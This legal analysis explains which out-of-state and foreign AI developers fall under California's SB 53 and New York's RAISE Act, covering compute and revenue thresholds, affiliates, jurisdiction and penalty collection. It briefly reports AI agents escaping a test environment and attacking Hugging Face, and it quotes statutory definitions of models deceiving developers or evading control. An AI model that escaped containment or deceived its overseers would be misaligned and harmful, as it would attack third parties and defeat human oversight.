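# Which Out-of-State and Foreign AI Developers California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act Cover

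## The two state laws and the bill that came before them

California and New York each have a law on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. California's is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both regulate frontier developers, meaning people or companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each model they release and report serious incidents to the state. A frontier developer with revenues above $500 million a year, counting its affiliates (companies under the same control), is a large frontier developer and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic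 risks.

Both laws place substantial obligations on the company that trains a frontier model, but none on a customer that only buys access to it, such as a hospital in Fresno. The company that trained the model may have no office in California or New York, so it's important to distinguish where a company has its headquarters, where it trains its models and where people use them. A developer in Seattle could train a model in a Texas data center and sell it to customers in Los Angeles and Brooklyn. A developer in Hangzhou could reach the same customers without any employees in the United States.

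Neither law's definition of a frontier developer mentions any of those places. A separate clause limits the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such clause, so lawyers have to infer how far it applies outside California. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, by Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, identifies this as one of the main differences between the two laws.

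### Training compute

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer repeatedly runs text and other data through the model, measures how far off its outputs are, and slightly adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Each pass consists of additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of these operations. 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A slow cluster of chips can reach the same total as a fast one by running longer.

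By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters would therefore pass the threshold of 10^26 operations after roughly 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is about 1.02 × 10^26. A developer with 25,000 chips, each sustaining 5 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach the threshold in 8 million seconds, or about three months.

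Both laws count computation beyond the first training run. California's statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, also counts any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A company that stops its first run at 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model. The statute's list does not include running the finished model for customers.

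Compute is a crude measure of danger, because better methods let a developer build a more capable model with fewer operations. But the number of operations is the same whether the chips are in Oakland, Texas or Taiwan, so a company outside the state can't get a model under the threshold by moving the training run.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required more of developers than either of the later laws does. Developers would have had to test whether their most powerful systems could cause critical harm and put guardrails in place, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office. The bill covered systems that cost over $100 million to train. In an unusual move, eight of California's members of Congress opposed the state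 bill, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Part of the dispute was whether a company could avoid the bill's requirements by leaving California.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Wiener complained that the veto left AI companies facing no binding restrictions from American policymakers, but promised to work with the governor's AI safety working group the following year. He more or less did so, and the legislative findings in SB 53, which he also wrote, cite the working group's recommendations and the governor's report on frontier AI. The bill dates from 7 January 2025, Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but replaced compulsory testing with compulsory disclosure.

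New York's law took two bills, and the law firm Wiley gives their dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a chapter amendment, a second bill that rewrites the one just signed. Lawmakers introduced that second bill, S8828, on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

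The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the December version's article and replaces it with a new one, much of it taken word for word from California's law. It also moves the effective date from ninety days after signing to 1 January 2027. A 2025 summary of the RAISE Act therefore probably describes provisions that no longer exist.

### What a covered developer must do

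Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk," which both laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

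Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. The report need only give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Developers that already publish a system card (a long technical document released alongside a model) can include the information there. All frontier developers must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

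Large frontier developers have more duties than other frontier developers. Each must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which it treats a model as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer chooses in California but the regulator must agree to in New York.

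Neither law sets its own safety standard, and Gluck notes that neither requires any specific test. The developer writes its own framework, which was previously only a promise, and the laws make breaking it an offense. New York may require slightly more than California, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California asks how it "approaches" them. Gluck reads the different verb as, at most, a modest push toward describing actual operations.

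Both laws also define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

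The main differences are in the machinery around these duties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did |
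| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Disclosure statement | None | Required of large frontier developers, who also pay a share of the office's costs |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

In practice, a developer serving both states will work to New York's reporting deadline, because it is shorter than California's and the countdown can start before the developer is sure that anything reportable has occurred.

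### Who enforces the laws

In both states the attorney general sues for the penalties, and the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report has broken the law, but neither statute sets a fine for that. For a company just over the $500 million revenue line, California's maximum fine per violation amounts to 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. It is a much smaller share for the companies that dominate the field, so the publicity of a lawsuit probably deters more than the fine does.

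New York's new office can impose one penalty without going to court. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a large frontier developer $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it, on top of any assessments owed. The RAISE Act rules out private lawsuits. In California, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, though employees can bring their own cases under the whistleblower provisions. Gluck's comparison, which is based on a January text of the New York amendment, lists court orders (injunctive relief) among the state's remedies, but the penalty section in the final text provides only for monetary penalties.

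New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Hochul said at the time that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office can make rules for carrying out the act and for further reporting and publication, so requiring such safeguards would probably need new legislation. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

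Registration had opened a week earlier. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January. Both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so New York is applying its law to out-of-state developers from the first day.

### Legal status in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, SB 53 was in force, and the RAISE Act's duties were due to begin four weeks later. News reports show no court order blocking either law, and Congress had not passed a statute overriding them.

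By then, the first serious event since SB 53 passed had failed to trigger the law. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how none of these incidents triggered the law. Pho reports that the state considered the Hugging Face attack below the reporting threshold. That is plausible under the law's definition, because a break-in that hurts nobody and falls far short of catastrophe counts only if the model also deceived its own developer in a way that points to a materially higher catastrophic risk.

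OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing ordinary bills that year. Anyone applying SB 53 should check whether the current code includes an amendment made in response.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI in November. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes but not SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can borrow violations of other laws, so SB 53 could still play a part. Either way, because OpenAI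 is based in San Francisco, the case will reveal little about how California's rules apply to developers in other states or countries.

Federal legislation is the larger threat to both laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act seems to fit that description. It is less clear whether the duty to publish a transparency report does, because that duty arises when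 a developer releases a model, not when it builds one.

Short of an act of Congress, the federal government has weaker tools against state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal move against these laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because a valid regulation that Congress has authorized can override state law. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The RAISE Act has no matching clause, but the Constitution produces the same result.

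Both laws also let the state office designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that follows the designated rule then satisfies the state's, though in New York it would still have to send the state a copy of every report.

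## Which developers are large enough to be covered

A developer's compute and revenue determine its obligations under both laws. The New York State Senate's final text of the RAISE Act defines frontier model, frontier developer, large frontier developer and affiliate almost word for word as AGORA's copy of SB 53 does. A developer that has worked out its size under one law can therefore nearly always use the same result for the other.

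Revenue, like compute, counts regardless of location. Sales to customers anywhere are included, and they don't have to come from AI. A carmaker in Stuttgart with $100 billion in sales that trains a frontier model meets the definition of a large frontier developer, even if the model has earned nothing and the company has never sold a car in California. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes SB 53 as applying to developers that train frontier models in California, but the statute contains no such limit. Whether a large enough developer has a sufficient connection to either state is a separate question.

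New York's RAISE Act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organization. A foreign government ministry that trained its own model would therefore probably fall outside the law, but a state-owned company would still count as a person. The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" when they do academic research. The December 2025 version had no geographic limit, so Stanford has lost an exemption it would have had under that version. SB 53 has no exemption for universities.

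### Which duties come with which size

A company that has never trained or started to train a frontier model has no obligations under either law, however large its revenue. For companies above the compute threshold, the extent of their obligations depends on their revenue.

| | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new frontier model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
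| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk and its own framework |
| Whistleblower rules (California only) | No retaliation, and notice of rights | The same, plus an anonymous reporting channel |
| Published framework, and summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement and fee (New York only) | No | Yes |
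| Attorney general's civil penalties under the act | No | Yes |

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins 2025) describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers, but both statutes impose it on every frontier developer. The attorney general can fine only developers above the revenue threshold. In California, however, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size and recover attorney's fees.

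### Counting compute

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens (6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^26). At 41 trillion tokens, the total is about 9.8 × 10^25, and the developer is outside both laws. The rule gives only an estimate, so a developer this close to the threshold would need to count its actual operations.

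Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Only those active parameters belong in the formula, so using a model's headline parameter count can overstate its training compute. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, would need about 417 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Using all trillion parameters in the formula would wrongly give about 17 trillion tokens.

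Because later training counts too, when a company becomes a frontier developer can depend on its plans. The definition includes anyone who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on its first run and then crosses the threshold with another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. If it planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it became a frontier developer on the first day of the first run. If it decided later, it became one when it started the reinforcement learning.

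The total seems to count the operations used to train a model and the models it was built from, not everything the company trains. If the same developer turns its 8 × 10^25 base into a coding model and a medical model, spending 1.5 × 10^25 on each, it has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations altogether. But each model's total is 9.5 × 10^25, so on the natural reading neither is a frontier model.

### Fine-tuning another company's model

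The compute test is hardest to apply to companies that build on another company's model. Suppose a hotel chain downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses 10^22 operations to train it to answer guests' questions. The definition of a frontier model includes the compute from the original training run, so the hotel chain's version is also a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer is based on how much compute "the person" used, and the hotel chain used one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

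Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, argues that SB 53 probably adds the compute used to train a base model to the compute another company uses to fine-tune it. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, and Curl suggests it might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service, if the base model was large enough. The statute's text offers some support for this reading, because its definition of a developer refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run, and SB 53 calls for liberal construction.

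Still, the narrower reading is better. If fine-tuning any frontier model were enough, the words about how much computing power the person has used would be redundant, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make parts of a statute redundant. The legislature also wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The hotel chain and Airbnb are probably both outside the law.

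Under the narrower reading, though, a startup could take an open-weight frontier model, train it further with 9 × 10^25 operations, and release something more capable than the original without being covered. Curl worries about application companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI building on open-weight models in this way. SB 1047 would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an equivalent rule.

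*More on SB 53*, a Substack post, asks whether the original developer must update its transparency report when an unaffiliated third party, perhaps anonymously, substantially alters its frontier model. A developer that published its weights last year isn't deploying the third party's version, so it probably doesn't have to file a new report, which would leave nobody to file one.

### Counting revenue

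The revenue test combines the gross revenues of the developer and its affiliates for the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediate companies.

A lab with $20 million in revenue is a large frontier developer if it trains a frontier model and its parent company, or a sister company under the same parent, earns $30 billion from advertising. A company therefore can't avoid that status by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary, even one incorporated abroad.

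An independent lab with $450 million in revenue is a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have been large under an earlier version of SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the week the bill passed, lists raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. A lab also doesn't become large until the year after its revenue passes the threshold. If the lab earns $450 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it stays in the lighter tier until 1 January 2028.

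Suppose a company with $100 billion in revenue buys 15 percent of that lab. The company's revenue counts only if it controls the lab, and neither law defines control. A 15 percent stake with one board seat would normally fall short. The case is harder if the same stake carries a right to appoint most of the board, or to veto the budget and fire the chief executive, and a court would have to decide it on the facts. New York will have some evidence of ownership, because a privately held large frontier developer must list in its disclosure statement everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did in the past five years. But only developers already in the upper tier have to file one.

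### Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company behind Qwen, takes in more than $100 billion a year, so it would be a large frontier developer as soon as it started training a frontier model. Whether it has done so is uncertain, because Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used for Qwen. Alibaba described Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as a model with over a trillion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. If every parameter were active, training would have taken about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. But Qwen3-Max is a mixture of experts, and with a trillion parameters it would cross the threshold only if at least about 46 percent of them were active. That would be very unusual, so the model was probably below the threshold.

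DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, has published the figures needed to estimate how much computation it used to train its V3 model. V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters (out of 671 billion) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models were still below the threshold, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. On those figures, DeepSeek had no obligations under SB 53, whatever its revenue.

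If DeepSeek does train a frontier model, the affiliate rule could matter more than DeepSeek's own sales. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed DeepSeek. If Liang controls both, the fund's revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold. Neither law specifies whether a fund's gross revenue includes trading gains or only management fees, and that could decide whether DeepSeek is large enough to be covered.

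Mistral, in Paris, is closest to the independent lab in the earlier example. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11 percent of it in 2025. That stake alone is unlikely to give ASML control, so its much larger revenue probably doesn't count toward Mistral's. Mistral said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. If each chip sustained 5 × 10^14 operations a second, the cluster would need more than two years to reach 10^26 operations, so that model was almost certainly below the threshold. If Mistral has since trained a model above the threshold, its tier when New York's duties begin in January will depend on its 2026 revenue, which is not yet final.

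These classifications are all for older models, and all three companies have had at least a year to train something bigger. Classifying their newest models requires the same calculations with newer figures: a compute total or an active parameter count for Alibaba, a current training figure and the fund's revenue for DeepSeek, and both compute and full-year sales for Mistral. The attorney general of either state would face the same difficulty, because only the developer knows its compute for certain.

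### The tests New York dropped

The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 measured size by spending. Under the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a frontier model had to use more than 10^26 operations and have a compute cost above $100 million. The duties applied to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The March 2026 rewrite replaced both cost tests with the $500 million revenue threshold.

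The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the change narrows the group of developers with the heaviest duties. That is true for a lab that spends heavily on compute and earns little. A lab with $200 million in compute spending and $50 million in revenue would have had every duty under the December version and now has only the basic ones.

By contrast, the change brings in some rich companies that train cheaply. The December version priced compute at average US cloud rates, so a foreign developer could not have lowered its figure by using its own chips or cheap electricity at home, but a fall in cloud rates could have lowered it. With chips that each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, which cost $100 million at $1.80 an hour and $83 million at $1.50. At the lower price, a company the size of Alibaba could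 have trained a model just over the compute threshold without being covered by the December version at all. Under the final text, the same model makes it a large frontier developer.

The rewrite also removed a clause on distillation, the training of a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The December version treated a student as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the student's own compute cost more than $5 million, even if the student used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the final text, as in California, a student counts only if its own training crosses that threshold.

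This helps foreign labs that build cheap models from the outputs of expensive American ones, but less than it first appears to. Suppose a lab in Hangzhou had distilled an American frontier model for $6 million. Under the December version, the resulting model would have been a frontier model, but the lab would not have been a large developer, because the law required more than $100 million in spending on frontier models. The lab would have needed 17 such projects before it had any obligations. The clause mainly reached companies that had already spent $100 million, many of which were distilling their own models.

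Curl warns that a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher model and releasing only a small student model with similar capabilities. This would avoid only some of the law's requirements. Training the teacher still makes the company a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer's framework must cover the teacher and the risks of using it internally. But releasing the student doesn't trigger a transparency report, so the public could be using a near-frontier model with no published risk assessment.

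### California's review of the definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department accepted public comments through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page until 1 June 2026. The state's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August, and the department does not appear to have published the report by early December.

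The statute directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that let a developer know before training whether it will be covered, and that outsiders can verify. These aims conflict with the most obvious ways to fix compute thresholds. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), by the legal research institute LawAI, warns that better algorithms and distillation could make such thresholds obsolete. Counting the compute used to train a teacher model toward the total for the student model distilled from it would close one gap, but a developer that distills a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used. Curl proposes adding up the compute of everyone who worked on a model while limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. That would cover more of the right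 companies but create a new dispute over what "substantial" means.

The department can't update the definition itself, though Curl writes that it can. According to the committee's analysis of SB 53, an earlier draft let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but the legislature replaced this power with the department's recommendations. Any change therefore needs a new statute. In New York, the oversight office must include any recommended updates to the RAISE Act in its own annual report, starting in 2028.

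*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that the choice of companies is still open. Separate recommendations that Newsom's office released on 18 November could make the size tests less important, because they propose baseline safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature took "all" literally, a developer such as DeepSeek could owe duties in California even if it never trained a model above 10^26 operations.

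## What connects a developer to California or New York

When a developer large enough to meet these laws' size thresholds is based in another state or country, three separate questions matter: whether the statute applies to it, whether a California or New York court has jurisdiction over it, and whether the state can collect a penalty if it wins. The statute can apply even if no court in the state has jurisdiction over the company, and a state that wins a penalty may be unable to collect it if the company keeps all its money abroad, for example in Hangzhou.

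### New York's test

Section 1425 limits the RAISE Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". Any one of the three is enough, and "in part" makes each easy to meet.

The clause applies to models rather than companies, so an office in Manhattan doesn't bring a developer under the act unless people there help build a frontier model or use one. Suppose a San Francisco lab has two frontier models, one on sale everywhere and one that only its researchers in California use. The act covers only the first. But once a model has a connection to New York, the duties extend to what the developer does with it elsewhere, so the lab's framework must address internal use of the first model even if all of that use happens in California.

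The New York State Senate's final text of the RAISE Act defines "deploy" but not "develop" or "operate", and it has no rule for where an online service is deployed. If a customer in Buffalo uses a model on a server in Oregon, the deployment could be in either state. A New York trial court faced a similar problem in *People v. World Interactive Gaming* (1999), when the attorney general sued over an online casino in Antigua. The court held that the gambling took place in New York because customers entered their bets there. By the same reasoning, a model that answers a customer in Buffalo is deployed at least partly in New York.

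Gluck and Morrison Foerster both paraphrase the last of the three links as models "operated" in New York, but the statute's word is "operating". A reader might assume from "operated" that the developer must run the model, whereas a model can be operating in New York no matter who runs it. This small difference could matter for open-weight models.

A model with a link to New York can still fall outside the RAISE Act because of who trained it. The act exempts academic research at colleges in the state. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a group of New York research institutions that share a computing center. Whether the Constitution lets New York favor its own universities is a separate question. The University of Michigan, a public university, may not need an exemption, because the act doesn't count governmental bodies as persons. SB 53 doesn't define "person."

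### Who has to register

Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the oversight office's costs. This requirement is narrower than section 1425 because it applies only when the developer itself acts in the state. If a model runs in New York only because an unrelated party copied it there, the act applies to the model, but the developer may not have to register.

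New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes describes the duty to register as applying to large frontier developers generally, but it does not apply to a developer with no connection to New York.

The statement must give the developer's names, its principal address, the address of any New York office, its major owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list will show which foreign developers accept that they have to register, but a developer missing from it could be either exempt or ignoring the law.

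The penalty subsection is badly drafted. It applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" partly in New York without a current filing. The act never defines a large frontier model, and "any person", read literally, could include a bank that runs another developer's open-weight model on its own servers. The penalty probably doesn't apply to the bank, because it is for lacking a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. A DIGIT rule on what counts as operating a model in New York would remove much of the doubt.

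Registering under the RAISE Act probably does not mean that a foreign developer consents to being sued in New York. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that treated registering to do business there as consent to being sued on any claim. But the RAISE Act has no such term, and New York's highest court refused in *Aybar v. Aybar* (2021) to infer consent from ordinary corporate registration. The state could still use the filing as evidence that the developer has some activity in New York.

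### How a court would interpret SB 53

SB 53 has no equivalent of section 1425. In AGORA's copy, the closest provision lets a whistleblower seek an injunction in any county where the violation allegedly occurred, or where "the person resides or transacts business". This provision only determines which county's court hears the request.

Gluck's overview describes SB 53 as "explicitly framed to go beyond state borders", which is weak evidence that the statute applies to a company in Texas. The more detailed entry in the same chart shows that the phrase refers to Newsom calling the law a blueprint, meaning a model for other governments to copy.

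California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 (SB 942), which is about labeling AI-generated content, covers systems that are publicly accessible in California. SB 53 has no such territorial limit. The legislature may have left one out because it didn't want one, or because it assumed the courts would supply the usual limit.

That usual limit is the presumption against extraterritoriality. California's courts presume that a statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless a contrary intention is clear or they can reasonably infer one from the law's language, purpose, subject or history. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in 1916, in *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury*, to deny workers' compensation for an injury in Alaska.

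*Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) shows how the presumption works today. Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona trained customers for Oracle, which then had its headquarters in California. The court looked at where the work took place rather than where the instructors or Oracle were based. It held that California's overtime law applied to the full days and weeks the instructors worked in California, but that they couldn't use the state's unfair-competition law to claim overtime for work in other states.

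*Ward v. United Airlines* (2020) involved flight crews who worked mostly outside California. The same court asked what kind of connection to the state was enough to trigger the particular provision at issue. Each of SB 53's duties could therefore require a different connection.

The transparency report requirement is the easiest to apply to out-of-state developers. It takes effect when a developer deploys a model, and selling access to people in Los Angeles is deployment in California, so the presumption against extraterritoriality doesn't block it. The whistleblower rules probably depend on where the employee works. They would protect a Texas lab's employee who works remotely from Fresno, but probably not one who works in Austin.

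The framework requirement is a harder case because it depends on being a large frontier developer, not on anything the company does in California. If a Texas lab never writes a framework, that failure occurs in Texas. But the legislature found that not all developers publish enough to protect the public, and it told courts to construe the act liberally. The dangers it had in mind, such as biological attacks and hacking, also cross state lines. A court would probably require a framework from a Texas lab with customers in California. If the lab had no customers, staff or computers there, a court would probably apply the presumption and not require one, even though the lab literally fits the definition.

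### Whether a court can hear the case

The state also needs personal jurisdiction, a court's power over the particular defendant. A company can be sued on any claim in a state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. In other states, the claim generally has to arise from or relate to contacts that the company chose to have with the state.

For online businesses, the leading recent case in California is *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought sportswear on his phone from a retailer that used Shopify, a Canadian company, to process payments. He alleged that Shopify had secretly installed tracking software on the phone and used the data to build a profile of him. Shopify argued that it had not singled out California because it treated shoppers everywhere the same way. The full federal appeals court for the western states let the case proceed, holding that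 a company can direct its conduct at California even if it does the same thing in every other state.

A lab that sells subscriptions to Californians is in much the same position. But *Briskin* doesn't bind California's state courts, and an SB 53 case would probably stay in those courts because a state's suit under its own law usually can't be moved to federal court. State precedents also support jurisdiction where there are sales. In *Snowney v. Harrah's* (2005), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit against Nevada hotels that had advertised to Californians and taken their bookings online.

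The precedents are much less favorable to jurisdiction when someone only publishes something. In *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002), a student in Indiana had helped post code for getting around DVD encryption. The California Supreme Court held, 4–3, that he couldn't be sued in California, even if he knew the code could hurt industries there. A foreign lab that gives away its model weights is in a similar position.

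New York has its own statute on suing defendants from outside the state, which covers claims that arise from transacting business in New York or contracting to supply goods or services there. Selling paid subscriptions to New Yorkers would easily qualify, but having a website they can merely visit normally would not.

### Collecting the money

Courts generally don't enforce another government's penalties. Under *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a law is penal in this sense if it punishes a wrong to the public rather than compensating a private victim. Fines under SB 53 and the RAISE Act clearly punish public wrongs, so a court in Paris or Hangzhou would very likely refuse to collect them.

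Even collecting a penalty in Texas could be difficult. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), Wisconsin won a judgment against a New Orleans insurer for failing to file its returns with the state, an offense similar to failing to file a disclosure statement. The US Supreme Court refused to hear Wisconsin's suit to collect. The Court later required states to honor each other's tax judgments, but it has not extended that requirement to penalties.

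In practice, a state collects from the assets a developer has inside its borders, such as a bank account, a rack of chips or money that local customers owe it. A company with thousands of paying customers in New York would almost certainly pay a $1 million fine, but one that gives its model weights away may have no assets there to seize.

The attorney general might do better to seek a court order than money. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. A foreign court would not have to enforce an order against selling an unregistered model in New York, but the order would do little about weights people had already downloaded.

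### Five cases

The table covers only the first question, whether each statute applies. It assumes every developer is a large frontier developer whose only connection to either state is the one described. "Text" means the statute's words settle the answer, and "inference" means a court could disagree.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A Texas lab sells subscriptions nationwide | Applies (inference) | Applies, and the lab must register (text) |
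| A lab trains in New York but sells nothing there | Applies only if the lab has customers or operations in California (inference) | Applies, and the lab must register (text) |
| A foreign company only posts downloadable weights | Probably applies to the release (inference) | Applies once anyone runs the model in New York (text); the company probably must register (inference) |
| An unrelated cloud company runs a foreign model in New York | Doesn't apply on this fact alone (inference) | Applies to the model (text); the developer may not have to register (inference) |
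| A developer blocks users in both states | Probably doesn't apply (inference) | Doesn't apply if nobody builds or runs the model in New York (text) |

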